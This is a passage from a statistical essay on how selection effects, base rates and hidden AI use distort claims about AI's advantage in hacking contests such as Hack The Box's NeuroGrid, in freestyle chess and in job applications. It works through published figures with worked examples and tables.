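| 27% against 16%, or "70% higher" | Those that solved at least one challenge, according to the report's cover | Solve rates |
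| 1.69 times the solve rate | Top 5% by "overall ranking percentile" | Mean of ratios, as for 3.2 |
| 4.1 times faster | Top 5%, and only those that solved the challenge in question | Median solve times |
| 36 challenges against 32 | The best team in each group | Number solved |

A mean of ratios gives a lot of weight to challenges that few human-only teams solved. Suppose 60% of AI teams and 40% of human-only teams solve one challenge, and 4% and 0.5% solve another. The ratios are 1.5 and 8, and their mean is 4.75, but the average AI team solves only about 1.6 times as many challenges as the average human-only team. Hack The Box says it chose this method to stop challenges with high participation from dominating the results. That is a legitimate aim, but the 3.2 figure does not mean that AI teams solved 3.2 times as many challenges.

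The 27% and 16% figures have been described in three ways. The report's summary presents them as the rates for AI and human-only teams in general. Its cover ties the 70% to teams that completed a challenge, and Hack The Box's press release says 16% was the rate for "top human-only teams". The cover's description is the most plausible. Human-only teams solved 19.1% of the Very Easy challenges and 5.9% of the Easy ones. If about a quarter of the challenges were at each of the four levels, as 0ca's list suggests, and solve rates were even lower on the harder ones, the overall rate for active human-only teams could not be much above 9%.

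On that reading, the figures show the effect of selecting teams by their results. Of the active teams, 87 of the 120 with AI and 441 of the 958 without it solved something. (The report prints the first share as 73.3%, but it is 72.5%.) Spread over all active teams, 27% becomes about 19.6% and 16% becomes about 7.4%, a ratio of 2.7. Leaving out the teams that solved nothing removes more than half of the human-only teams but only about a quarter of the AI teams, which lowers the ratio to 1.7. The exclusion has nothing to do with how expert anyone was before the contest.

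The speed figure changes more between documents. According to the report, AI teams in the top 5% completed challenges 4.1 times faster. The press release describes this as "up to 4.1x more output for elite teams", which is a different claim. If elite AI teams had solved 4.1 times as many challenges, elite human-only teams could have averaged no more than 9 of the 36, and the report's solve-rate ratio for that tier is only 1.69.

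Speed comparisons also have a selection problem, because a team has a solve time only for challenges it solved. If AI enables a weak team to finish a challenge after two days, that slow time enters the AI group's figures, while a similar team without AI never finishes and adds no time to its group's figures. This makes AI look slower than it is. Across all solving teams, AI teams were 43% faster in the report but marginally slower on average according to Help Net Security. The report uses medians, so a different kind of average may explain part of the disagreement.

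### Whether the advantage narrows with expertise

"Top 5%" describes how a team finished, which depends on its skill, its luck and, for an AI team, its AI. A mediocre team counts as elite if its agent is excellent enough, while a bad agent may keep an excellent team out of the top 5%. To find out whether AI helps experts less, Hack The Box would need a measure of expertise from before the contest, such as results from earlier contests, and its report gives none.

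The meaning of the top 5% tier also depends on whether teams are ranked within each group or in one pooled ranking, and the report's phrase "overall ranking percentile" could refer to either. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and AI adds one standard deviation to every team's score. The top 5% within each group would be 6 AI teams and 48 human-only teams, and the AI teams' average score would still be one standard deviation higher.

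A pooled ranking would put about 54 teams in the top 5%. With groups of this size, about 23 or 24 of those teams would have AI, and their average score would differ from that of the other top teams by only about 0.17 standard deviations. The pooled tier works like the cut-off in a qualifying round, so the advantage would seem to shrink sharply at the top even though AI helped every team equally.

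Hack The Box probably ranked the groups separately. Requiring every team to have solved at least one challenge sets a low bar for both groups, yet it brings the ratio down to 1.7, so a ratio of 2.84 in a pooled top 25% would be surprising. This is a guess, because the two calculations average differently. If the groups were ranked separately, the figure of 1.69 depends on six AI teams, and a single team can change their solve rate on a challenge by 17 percentage points. Even then, the top teams in the two groups are comparable in skill only if the groups started out alike and AI didn't change the order of the teams within its group.

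Ratios are also limited because a solve rate can't exceed 100%, even if the groups are perfectly comparable. The AI teams can solve a challenge at 3.2 times the human-only rate only if that rate is 31% or less. Human-only teams at the top of a ranking solve a good share of the challenges, which leaves little room for a large ratio.

Suppose AI multiplies every team's odds of solving a challenge by four. A team with a 10% chance then has a 31% chance with AI, and a team with a 50% chance has an 80% chance. The ratio of the chance with AI to the chance without it falls from 3.1 for the weaker team to 1.6 for the stronger one, close to the fall that Hack The Box reports, even though AI's effect on the odds is the same for both. The stronger team gains more in percentage points, 30 compared with 21.

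The advantage may still narrow with expertise, since a tool that supplies standard techniques would probably do little for people who already know them. But the published series would look much the same if the advantage didn't narrow, so it is a weak basis for the report's advice to use a different AI strategy for each career stage, particularly as that advice includes more training, which the company sells. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* calls NeuroGrid a cleaner test than the company's 2026 contest because it separated the two kinds of team, but the teams had chosen their own sides, so separating them didn't make them alike.

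### The best of 958 and the best of 120

The comparison of 36 challenges with 32 needs no tiers, only the best team from each group. Here the size of the groups matters, because a larger group has more chances to include someone exceptional. For *n* independent draws from a standard bell curve, the expected value of the highest is

```
expected best of n  =  ∫ z × n × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(n−1) dz
```

The factor *n* × φ(*z*) accounts for any one of the *n* draws landing at *z*, and Φ(*z*) raised to the power *n* − 1 is the chance that all the others are lower. The expected highest draw is about 3.2 for 958 draws and 2.6 for 120. If AI made no difference and both groups were equally good, we would expect the best human-only team to beat the best AI team by about 0.6 standard deviations. Even if AI raised every AI team's score by half a standard deviation, the best team would still come from the human-only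 group more often than not.

The real groups weren't equally good on average, and scores capped at 36 don't follow a bell curve, so the calculation can't measure how much of the gap in NeuroGrid came from the number of teams in each group. There may also have been fewer than 120 effectively independent AI teams. One team, 0ca, used models from several large companies, and if other teams used the same models, many of their failures would have coincided.

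Group size affects results on the hardest challenges in the same way. If one team in 200 can solve a challenge, there is a 55% chance that none of 120 teams solves it, but less than a 1% chance that none of 958 does. Three challenges had no solves from AI teams, and 0ca notes that the top human-only team solved all three. Two of the three were rated Hard, and each counts as a ratio of zero in the average for that level, which contributes to the report's finding that AI's advantage falls from 3.89 on Medium challenges to 2.97 on Hard ones. These AI teams failed where some people succeeded, which the report takes as a sign of a ceiling on what AI can do, but establishing a limit for AI teams in general would take more attempts.

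A group's share of the top places depends on how spread out its scores are, as well as on its size. Suppose two equally large groups have the same average score, and the bar is so high that 1% of the first group clears it. If the second group's scores are 1.3 times as spread out, 3.7% of that group will clear the bar. Users of a tool that helps some teams a great deal and wastes others' time could therefore fill the top places even if their average score is no higher. If a tool instead made teams more alike, so that their scores were 0.8 times as spread out, only about 0.2% would clear the bar.

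### Palisade Research's comparison of top teams

Both effects also operated in a smaller contest that Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, organised with Hack The Box in March 2025. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that 403 teams registered for 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Of these, 152 human teams and 6 AI teams solved at least one challenge. Palisade ran two agents itself, bringing the total to seven AI agents. All the agents worked without human help, so the contest compared AI with people and didn't measure how much AI improves a person's performance.

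Petrov and Volkov report that the best agent came 20th, in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of those that solved anything. Both percentages are correct, but anyone who quotes only the first is counting 245 teams that solved nothing among those the agent beat.

They also conclude that the AI teams were as fast as top human teams. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes the chart behind this conclusion, which compares the median of the top 3 of 7 agents, meaning the second-best agent, with the median of the top 10 of 152 human teams. If all the scores came from the same bell curve, the second-best agent would be expected to score about 0.8 standard deviations above average, and the median of the top 10 human teams about 1.8 above. The two lines on the chart almost coincide, so these agents were on the whole well ahead of the typical active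 human team. Comparing the top of a small group with the top of a large one makes AI look less impressive here than it was.

The agents weren't a random sample of AI systems, though. Palisade invited nine security start-ups, but none accepted, and most of the entrants from outside Palisade were volunteers. One team had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another had spent 17. Petrov and Volkov were asking whether anyone could build an agent that performs this well in such a contest. The best result among enthusiasts is reasonable evidence for that, but it tells us little about what an ordinary user would get from the same models.

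A ceiling on scores also limited what the contest could show. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. (Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts five of eight.) The four ranked 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd, separated only by speed, which breaks ties. *CAI* (2025), a paper about the best-placed agent, notes that AI scores were more concentrated than human scores and suggests that AI teams are more consistent. The ceiling could also explain this concentration, since most of the agents had almost no room to score differently.

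Palisade's next contest had 8,129 registered human teams and 62 challenges, which left more room for top scores to differ. The same agent solved 20 and came 859th, while the other three agents solved between two and five. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with external machines, for which Palisade's agents weren't designed, so the drop doesn't measure AI's ability alone.

Petrov and Volkov used this second contest to estimate how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI fails at it half the time. They defined experts by leaderboard position, which is again a tier based on results. Teams rank highly partly because they solved these same challenges, and did so quickly. Petrov and Volkov repeated the estimate with different percentages of top teams as the experts and got answers of a similar order of magnitude, around an hour, so their rough estimate doesn't depend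 much on the cutoff. An exact ratio between AI and "expert" performance would be more sensitive to it.

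## What the share of AI users among winners can show

Contest organisers sometimes report how many of the winners used AI. "60% of the winners used AI" gives the chance that a winner was an AI user, but someone deciding whether to use AI wants to know the chance that an AI user wins. These can be very different numbers. Getting from one to the other takes the base rate, which is the share of AI users among all entrants, and Bayes' rule:

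```
P(win | AI)  =  P(AI | win) × P(win) / P(AI)
```

P(AI | win) is the published share of winners who used AI, P(win) is the fraction of entrants who win, and P(AI) is the base rate of AI use among entrants. Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest, 100 win, and 60 of the winners used AI.

| AI users among the 1,000 entrants | AI users who win | Other entrants who win | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
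| 300 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 40 of 700 (5.7%) | 4.1 |
| 600 | 60 of 600 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 1 |
| 800 | 60 of 800 (7.5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.32 |

An organiser could publish the same 60% for all three rows, but if AI users and non-users were otherwise alike, AI would be helpful in the first row, useless in the second and harmful in the third.

The odds ratio in the last column is the odds of winning with AI divided by the odds of winning without it. In the first row, 60 AI users win and 240 lose, while 40 non-users win and 660 lose, so the ratio is (60/240) ÷ (40/660), or 4.1. Comparing AI use among winners and losers gives the same ratio. The odds that a winner used AI are 60 to 40, the odds that a loser did are 240 to 660, and the first divided by the second is again 4.1. A researcher can therefore estimate the odds ratio by asking a sample of winners and a sample of losers whether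 they used AI, but not by asking winners alone.

### When skilled people choose AI more often

An odds ratio calculated this way includes everyone who entered, so it avoids collider bias at the cut-off, but skill can still confound it.

Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's result, and 200 of the 1,000 entrants are skilled. Each skilled entrant has a 0.3 chance of winning and each of the others has a 0.05 chance, which again gives 100 winners. Half of the skilled entrants use AI, but only a tenth of the rest do. Of the 180 AI users, 34 win (18.9%), compared with 66 of the 820 others (8.0%). The odds ratio is 2.7 only because skilled entrants are more likely both to use AI and to win.

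If there are two levels of skill and AI has no effect, AI users can be *r* times as likely to win as the others only if skilled people are at least *r* times as common among AI users as among the others, and at least *r* times as likely to win as unskilled people. In the example, AI users are 2.3 times as likely to win. Skilled people are 4.6 times as common among them and six times as likely to win, so both conditions hold. Contests easily meet the second condition because they are designed for skilled people to win. The first depends on who adopts AI, which organisers seldom measure.

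### When people hide their AI use

The calculation also requires the organiser to know who used AI. In the first row of the table, 60 of the 100 winners and 240 of the 900 losers used it, and the true odds ratio is 4.1. If half of the users in each group do not disclose their use and the organiser counts them as non-users, the ratio drops to 2.8. When winners and losers hide their use at the same rate, the two groups look more alike than they are.

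But winners and losers may well hide AI use at different rates. If the rules restrict AI, winners have more reason to hide it because they could lose a prize. If three quarters of the winning users hide it and half of the losing users do, the observed ratio is 1.1 instead of the true 4.1, and the apparent advantage almost disappears. Organisers also examine winners more closely, though. If their checks expose every winning user in the same contest while half of the losing users stay hidden, the observed ratio is 9.8.

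### Agents in the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

In May 2026, some teams in Hack The Box's yearly hacking contest for companies registered accounts for AI agents alongside those of their human members. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports 93 agent accounts across 54 teams. Seventeen of the top 25 teams (68%) and 33 of the top 100 had at least one.

Of the top 25 teams, 17 (68%) had an agent account, but those 17 were only 31% of the 54 teams with an account. Another 21 teams with an account finished outside the top 100.

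Whether 31% is high depends on how the other teams did, which depends on how many there were. The brief doesn't give the number of teams. It says agent accounts were 2.7% of registered accounts, which implies about 3,440 accounts, but a team could have 1 to 30 players. Before the event, Hack The Box promised companies a comparison with "over 1,000 corporate squads", though this was an advertising claim. CTFtime (2025), a site that lists hacking contests, shows 551 teams for the previous year's edition. The ratios below use these two team counts and a much lower one.

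| Total teams, if | Share with an agent account | Reached top 25, with and without one | Odds ratio, top 25 | Odds ratio, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 18.0% | 31% and 3.3% | 14 | 4.2 |
| 551 | 9.8% | 31% and 1.6% | 28 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 31% and 0.8% | 54 | 21 |

The ratio for the top 100 is safely above 1, since it would fall to 1 only if there were about 164 teams, with an average of 21 accounts each. Its size is very uncertain, and it nearly doubles between the second row and the third.

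In its press release, Hack The Box (2026) compares the 68%, which is a share of teams, with the 2.7% of accounts that belonged to agents. The correct base rate is the share of teams with an agent account, which is probably between 5% and 10%.

Counting by team also makes larger teams more likely to be counted as AI users. If each account had an independent 2.7% chance of belonging to an agent, the chance of a team including at least one agent would be 10% with 4 accounts and 56% with 30. Large teams can also cover more of a board with over 40 challenges in 12 categories. Some of the association could therefore come from big companies entering big teams, but the brief doesn't include the team sizes needed to check this.

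Teams that barely took part would also inflate the ratio. More than a quarter of the human-only teams that registered for NeuroGrid never attempted a challenge. If the 2026 contest had many such teams, few of them would have set up an agent, so most of them would be in the "without" group with no chance of a high place.

The labels are also unreliable. Hack The Box allowed every team to use AI as a "co-pilot", for example to write scripts or summarise logs, so teams without an agent account could still have used AI. Autonomous and semi-autonomous solving was against the rules and teams could lose their prize for it, so leading teams had a reason to run an agent quietly through a person's account. The organisers could ask only shortlisted teams to explain their solves or give interviews. There are also errors in the other direction. Only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, so at least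 8 of the 54 teams had an agent account that did nothing.

Hack The Box writes in its brief that the association "does not prove that agents caused stronger performance", and the press release repeats this caution. But the same page of the brief has the heading "AI amplified prepared teams", which makes a claim about cause and also about preparation, though nobody measured preparation.

Help Net Security draws the opposite conclusion, that the people who brought agents were those "who least needed help". As with NeuroGrid's top 5%, this infers skill from a final ranking that the agents may have changed. For skill alone to explain the result at 551 teams, strong teams would have to be about 20 times as common among the teams with agents as among the rest. That is a large difference, though not an absurd one if setting up a working agent takes money and expertise. Results from the same teams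 in the 2024 and 2025 editions, before most of them had agents, could help settle the question.

### Newcomers among the top scorers

The same arithmetic applies to any trait of winners. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour hacking contest on a university campus. Of its 95 entrants, 41 joined the study and got access to an AI assistant built for the event. Eight of the ten highest scorers had attended two or fewer earlier contests. This count alone doesn't show that AI lets newcomers beat veterans, because newcomers may have been just as common among all the entrants.

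But few of the participants were veterans. Of the 41, 17 had never attended a contest and another 19 had attended between one and four, so 88% had attended four or fewer. The published categories don't separate people with two earlier contests from people with three, so the base rate for "two or fewer" could be anywhere from 21 to 36 of 41. The minimum is 21 because four of the eight top scorers were at their first contest, and the other four must come from the middle category, which adds them to the 17 first-timers.

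| People with two or fewer earlier contests | Top ten | Other 31 participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 of 41 (lowest possible) | 8 | 13 | 5.5 |
| 36 of 41 (highest possible) | 8 | 28 | 0.43 |

The figure of eight out of ten is consistent with inexperienced people being either over-represented or under-represented at the top. The figures for complete beginners are exact: they were 4 of the top ten (40%) and 17 of all 41 people (41%), the closest match possible with a group of ten.

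The result is clearer for knowledge of the subject. Seven of the eight rated their knowledge of security as intermediate or better, compared with 19 of the 41 participants. So the high scorers with little contest experience mostly weren't novices in security. Tang and colleagues make the same point and attribute the highest scores to people strong in both security and AI.

Everyone in the study had AI access, so these results don't measure uplift. Tang and colleagues suggest, however, that skill with AI can make up for gaps in security knowledge. They report that 64% of participants with low security expertise and high AI expertise reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with neither kind of expertise solved one challenge or none.

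This finding has two problems. The paper measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person said they had already solved with AI, and someone who has solved more than five has shown some talent for security challenges, however they rate their own knowledge. The percentages also don't fit the paper's own table of participants. Only three people had high security expertise and low AI expertise, and the totals imply that only three had low security expertise and high AI expertise, but 64% can't be a share of three people. Perhaps the calculation used different cut-offs, but the size of this last group is unclear.

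Hidden use is possible here as well. The researchers have chat logs from 38 of the 41 participants, and those logs cover only the assistant the researchers provided, not any other chatbot a participant may have used.

### Seven finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems that find and repair software vulnerabilities without human help. All seven finalists in 2025 used large language models, so the contest provides no comparison between using AI and not using it. The systems differed in how much they depended on these models.

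Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* sorts the finalists into three groups. Trail of Bits (a security company and itself a finalist), Shellphish and LACROSSE started from conventional tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, and added language models to them. Theori and a team called all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain let language models do most of the reasoning and used conventional tools for checking. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug mixed the two approaches.

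The company calls this grouping its best guess, based on interviews and without seeing anyone's code. But it published the grouping before the results came out, so nobody could have changed the labels to fit the ranking.

Team Atlanta won, Trail of Bits came second and Theori third, one from each camp. But seven teams are too few for their ranks to show whether relying on language models made a difference. If the order had been pure luck, the top three would have come from three different camps about a third of the time (12 of the 35 possible trios). Even the best possible result for the language-model camp, with its two teams finishing first and second, would happen by luck once in 21 contests.

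The camps also differed in ways unrelated to finding bugs. Trail of Bits thought the most likely deciding factor was how each team handled patches under the scoring rules. Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta never submitted a patch without proof that the vulnerability could be triggered, while Theori was willing to submit up to two speculative patches for every proven one. A difference in final scores between Theori and Shellphish could come from their patch policies, their language models, or something else.

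The final shows that a team could get there by any of the three routes, but not which route gives the best odds. Two of the seven finalists (29%) relied mainly on language models. Such teams advanced at a lower rate than the others if they made up half of the semifinal, but at a higher rate if they made up a tenth of it.

The eliminated teams would supply this base rate and show how each approach fails. A design that usually fails but occasionally works very well appears in the final only when it succeeds. The record would need to describe each system as it was in the semifinal, since the finalists had time to rebuild theirs afterwards. The seven finalists planned to release their code, which would let anyone check how their systems worked. Equally good descriptions of the eliminated systems would help more in comparing approaches than further study of the finalists.

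### The amateurs who won at freestyle chess

In chess, people have given even more weight to a single winner. In 2005 the website Playchess hosted a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of human players and computers. Grandmasters entered with their own computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers.

Former world chess champion Garry Kasparov drew a lesson from this in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay in the New York Review of Books. He argued that weak players with machines and a better process had outperformed both a strong computer alone and strong players with machines and a worse process. Writers on AI at work have often repeated this claim.

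One win shows that amateurs with computers could beat grandmasters with computers. To know whether they generally do, we also need to know about the other entrants. Suppose 40 amateur teams enter, each with a 1% chance of winning, along with five grandmaster teams that each have a 12% chance. An amateur team will win 40% of such tournaments, even though each grandmaster team is 12 times as likely to win as each amateur team.

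The evidence that the winners had a better process is also weak. Kasparov credited them with skill at steering their computers into the right positions, which is quite plausible, but the main evidence that their process was better is that they won. Testing the idea would require describing how every team worked, preferably before knowing the results, and checking whether the teams with better methods finished higher. Cramton and Stephen were weak players by chess rating, but chess ratings don't measure how well a person works with a chess program, and they may have been among the strongest people there at that.

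In a later study, *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (2023), Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared conventional chess tournaments with ones that allowed computers. They found that ability in the computer-assisted games was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ability in ordinary chess. This suggests that working with a machine is a separate skill, which supports part of what Kasparov said. The negative relationship is harder to interpret because people choose which tournaments to enter. If either ability draws them to computer-assisted events, the two could look negatively related there for the same reason that talent and beauty do in Hollywood.

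Tang and colleagues' chat logs offer some evidence on process in hacking, because they recorded people's methods as they worked. Participants with more AI expertise used deliberate prompting strategies more often than those with less (66% compared with 23%) and succeeded in more of their attempts (62% compared with 27%). This fits the idea that method matters, but the participants with better methods had also solved more security challenges beforehand, so their results may owe as much to their security knowledge as to their prompting.

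## When AI helps people qualify but is absent afterwards

Some competitions allow AI in the early stages and forbid it later, unlike freestyle chess, where players kept their computers until the last game. A team may qualify online with a chatbot and then play an in-person final where chatbots are forbidden. An applicant may write essays with ChatGPT and then have to teach a trial lesson without it.

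AI users who qualify will then tend to do worse than the other finalists in the later stage. The truncated-normal result implies that they are less skilled on average, and they no longer have AI to make up the difference. AI can erode skill, but the same results would appear if it had not changed anyone's skill, so observers who see these users struggle without AI may wrongly conclude that it made them less skilled.

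### Weaker finalists or lost skill

In the first example, a contest with 400 entrants, finalists who had used AI to qualify did worse than the others only because AI had changed who advanced. In a hypothetical second contest, AI doesn't change who advances, but relying on it lowers each user's chance of success in the final by 7.6 percentage points. Someone who sees only the final can't tell the two contests apart.

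| With AI and without | AI only changes who advances | AI only lowers skill |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the final | 36.7% and 44.3% | 36.7% and 44.3% |
| Share of finalists who were skilled before the contest | 66.7% and 85.7% | 85.7% and 85.7% |
| Success of those skilled finalists | 50% and 50% | 42.4% and 50% |
| Success if all 400 entrants played the final | 30% and 30% | 22.4% and 30% |

The last three rows separate the explanations, but they require more data than a final produces. Organisers could fill in the second and third by giving an unaided test before the contest, and the last by giving everyone another afterwards, including those who were eliminated. The earlier test has to be accurate, because if it measures skill only roughly, finalists who used AI will still tend to be weaker than other finalists with the same mark.

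The qualifying score cannot replace an earlier test. If someone used AI in the qualifier but not in the final, the drop in their score includes the loss of any help AI gave. People who advance also had some luck in the qualifier, on average, so their scores would tend to fall even if they had never used AI.

Separate evidence indicates that AI can harm skill. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, describes an experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, in which access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams without AI by 17%. An AI tutor that gave hints caused no such loss. Yao mentions no minimum practice grade for sitting the exam, so a cut-off probably does not explain the lower exam grades.

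Yao also cites a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After AI assistance arrived, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop could partly reflect a change in the patients, but the doctors didn't have to qualify for these procedures by using AI. Real loss of skill is therefore a serious possibility in contests too, and could occur alongside selection.

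### LakeCTF's final without AI

LakeCTF is a hacking contest at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. CTFtime lists 498 teams in the contest's 24-hour online qualifier in November 2025. Ten university teams went on to the final in Lausanne on 1 May 2026, where the organisers banned all generative AI, including autocomplete in code editors. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* says they won't enforce the ban and will rely on trust.

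It is unclear whether teams could use AI in the qualifier. The organisers write in the policy that every finalist team wanted something done about AI, which suggests they introduced the ban after the qualifier. A member of the winning team told EPFL (2026) that it was fun to "get rid of AI" and play as in the old days. AI had evidently become normal in such contests, but we can't tell from this what the rules were in November.

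The winners of the final, a team called pls carry :3, had come tenth in the qualifier. NUS GreyHats, who had tied on points for first place in the qualifier, came ninth of ten. It would be easy to conclude that the GreyHats had depended on AI and the winners hadn't, but nobody has published a record of which teams used it. (One team in the qualifier was called Gonna Use AI. It came 352nd.)

There are more ordinary explanations. The finalists' qualifying scores were close together, with the lowest at 85% of the highest, so a little luck could have changed their order. The final came five months later and included unusual tasks, such as playing Mortal Kombat and using string to get a plastic duck out of a paddling pool. The other eight finalists finished in nearly the same order as they had qualified. To learn anything about AI from these rankings, we would need to know how much each team used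 it in November and how well each had done without it before then.

### When every finalist used AI

AI may have become more important in qualifiers since then. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) says players widely report that AI suddenly got better at hacking contests around January and February 2026. The paper draws on published benchmarks, three interviews, community discussions and its authors' own experience as competitors.

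An organiser of the RITSEC hacking contest, writing on sylvie.fyi, reports a widespread opinion among players that nobody could place well in the team DiceGang's 2026 qualifier without using AI, though this is an impression rather than a count. RITSEC itself banned using AI to solve challenges. Of the top 50 teams in CTFtime's rankings, 36 took part, and the organisers disqualified 28 of them.

Overall, they disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams, but they mainly checked the top of the scoreboard and believe there were many more offenders. The two proportions therefore can't show how much more common AI use was among strong teams.

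If the players are right about DiceGang's qualifier, a final drawn from such a round would include only AI users. The score model from earlier shows how the share of AI users in the final grows as AI becomes worth more points. Suppose 1,000 people enter, half of them with AI, and luck and skill vary equally in the first round. Whenever AI's value rises, the organisers raise the cut-off by the same amount, so half of the AI users always advance.

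| Points that AI adds | Finalists with AI | Finalists without AI | How much more skilled those without AI are, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 120 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 250 | 39 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 250 | 8 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 250 | usually none | no comparison possible |

The more AI helps people qualify, the weaker its users look in the final and the fewer non-users there are to compare them with. If every finalist used AI, AI use doesn't vary among them, so it can't be associated with anything. Similarly, programmers all need a computer to reach a final, but owning one doesn't distinguish the best finalists from the worst.

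Comparing finalists who used a lot of AI with those who used a little brings back the original bias if heavy use helped weaker teams qualify. Differences in use can be large. Macaulay and colleagues mention a team that reportedly spent around $8,000 on AI models during a single contest in October 2025.

Organisers would again need the base rate of AI use among all entrants. Another contest, KalmarCTF, has collected something close to this by letting teams declare that they had made little use of AI and giving those teams a separate scoreboard. That scoreboard had no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie.

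### Applications written with AI

Job applications are also a qualifying round, and AI can improve an application without improving the applicant's skills. Applicants who are hired may still use AI, since many employers allow it at work. But if an employer wants to know what applicants can do unaided, or how well they understand the field, an AI-written application may hide this.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) measured how much harder AI makes it to identify expertise. According to Columbia Business School, more than 1,100 people each wrote four job applications or startup pitches, two in their own field and two outside it, using ChatGPT for one of each pair. More than 800 evaluators, including experienced hiring managers and investors, then assessed the submissions.

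Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors in inferring writers' expertise by the equivalent of 4 to 9%. The evaluators also wanted 6 to 9% more of other, costlier evidence, such as background investigations.

Cowgill and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the quality of an application is the sum of effort, expertise, luck and a boost from AI that differs from person to person. Suppose everyone makes the same effort, and expertise and luck each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the quality of an application accounts for half of the variation in expertise. If AI adds a boost that has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to expertise, this share falls to 40%, because the boost only adds noise. But if experts get more from AI, so that the covariance between boost and expertise is 0.5, the share rises to 64%.

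In the experiments, AI seemed to help non-experts slightly more, though the evidence is weak (covariance = −0.012, *p* = 0.072). Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more, and the evaluators became more accurate. AI therefore doesn't always make applications less informative.

The great advantage of this design is that Cowgill and colleagues knew the true expertise of every writer, including those who did not impress an evaluator, so no cut-off left gaps in the data. However, they measured judgements of expertise, not job performance.

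In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied real hiring on Freelancer.com, a website where employers pay people for one-off tasks. They used a language model to score how closely each coder's proposal was tailored to the job. Before chatbots became common, a one-standard-deviation increase in this score raised a coder's chance of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26. Tailoring took effort, and coders who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job. After chatbots spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting whether the coders they hired would complete the job.

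Selection is unlikely to explain why the link between tailoring and ability vanished after chatbots arrived. It could in principle hide such a link, because completion is known only for the coders who were hired, and someone hired despite a generic proposal probably had other strengths, such as a good reputation. But this distortion should have been greater before chatbots, when employers cared more about tailoring, and the link was still visible then. A more plausible alternative is that AI helped with the coding itself, which could have allowed weaker coders to finish jobs too.

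Galdin and Silbert also estimate that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often, if proposals carried no information. These figures come from a simulation based on data from before chatbots, not from observed hiring. In the same simulation, wages fall by 5% and employers end up very slightly better off, apparently because the lower wages make up for hiring less able people.

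### Ratings from employers who hired

An earlier experiment directly tested whether employers were disappointed. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, followed 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in June and July 2021. Half, chosen at random, got a tool that flagged spelling, grammar and style problems in their profiles, which served as their résumés. The tool was not a chatbot and couldn't write the résumé for them.

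Among people whose profiles the site approved, employers hired about 3.1% of those without the tool within a month and 3.3% of those with it, a relative increase of 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). Employers then privately rated the people they had hired on a ten-point scale, and the average was 8.835 for workers without the tool and 8.84 for workers with it. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that better writing helps employers recognise ability, and that the tool didn't mislead them into hiring worse people.

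The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look, because most of the people hired with the tool would have been hired anyway. If the tool kept nobody from being hired, then 100 of every 108 people hired with it would have been hired without it, and the other 8 were hired because of it. If those 8 were rated a full point lower than the rest, the average rating would fall by only 0.07, about the size of the standard error (0.072).

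The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the averages only if those 8 workers were about 2.7 points worse, which is more than one standard deviation of the ratings. Van Inwegen and colleagues' own figures don't fit the claim in their introduction that they could have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Their later analysis supports only the weaker claim that it would be surprising if the extra workers were a full standard deviation worse.

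The pay data offer some support for their conclusion. Workers with the tool earned 8.4% more per hour, and employers who pay more should be easier to disappoint. But the evidence for the pay difference is borderline (*p* = 0.059), and it too comes only from people who were hired.

Employers' satisfaction with the people they hired can therefore rule out that the extra workers were very bad, but not that they were moderately worse. It also can't show whether a better applicant was turned down, because employers rate only the people they hire. The result doesn't carry over to chatbots either, because they can supply the content of an application as well as correct it. Van Inwegen and colleagues expected writing technology to "ruin" writing as a signal, which fits what Galdin and Silbert later found.

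### Graders who use AI

Employers can also use AI to decide who advances. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025, hosted by the poverty research network J-PAL) reports a test of this with a Ghanaian charity that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools. Applicants answer six essay questions, each marked from 1 to 5. The charity invites those with at least 18 points to an in-person assessment that includes a mock lesson, and makes an offer to those who average at least 50 out of 100 there.

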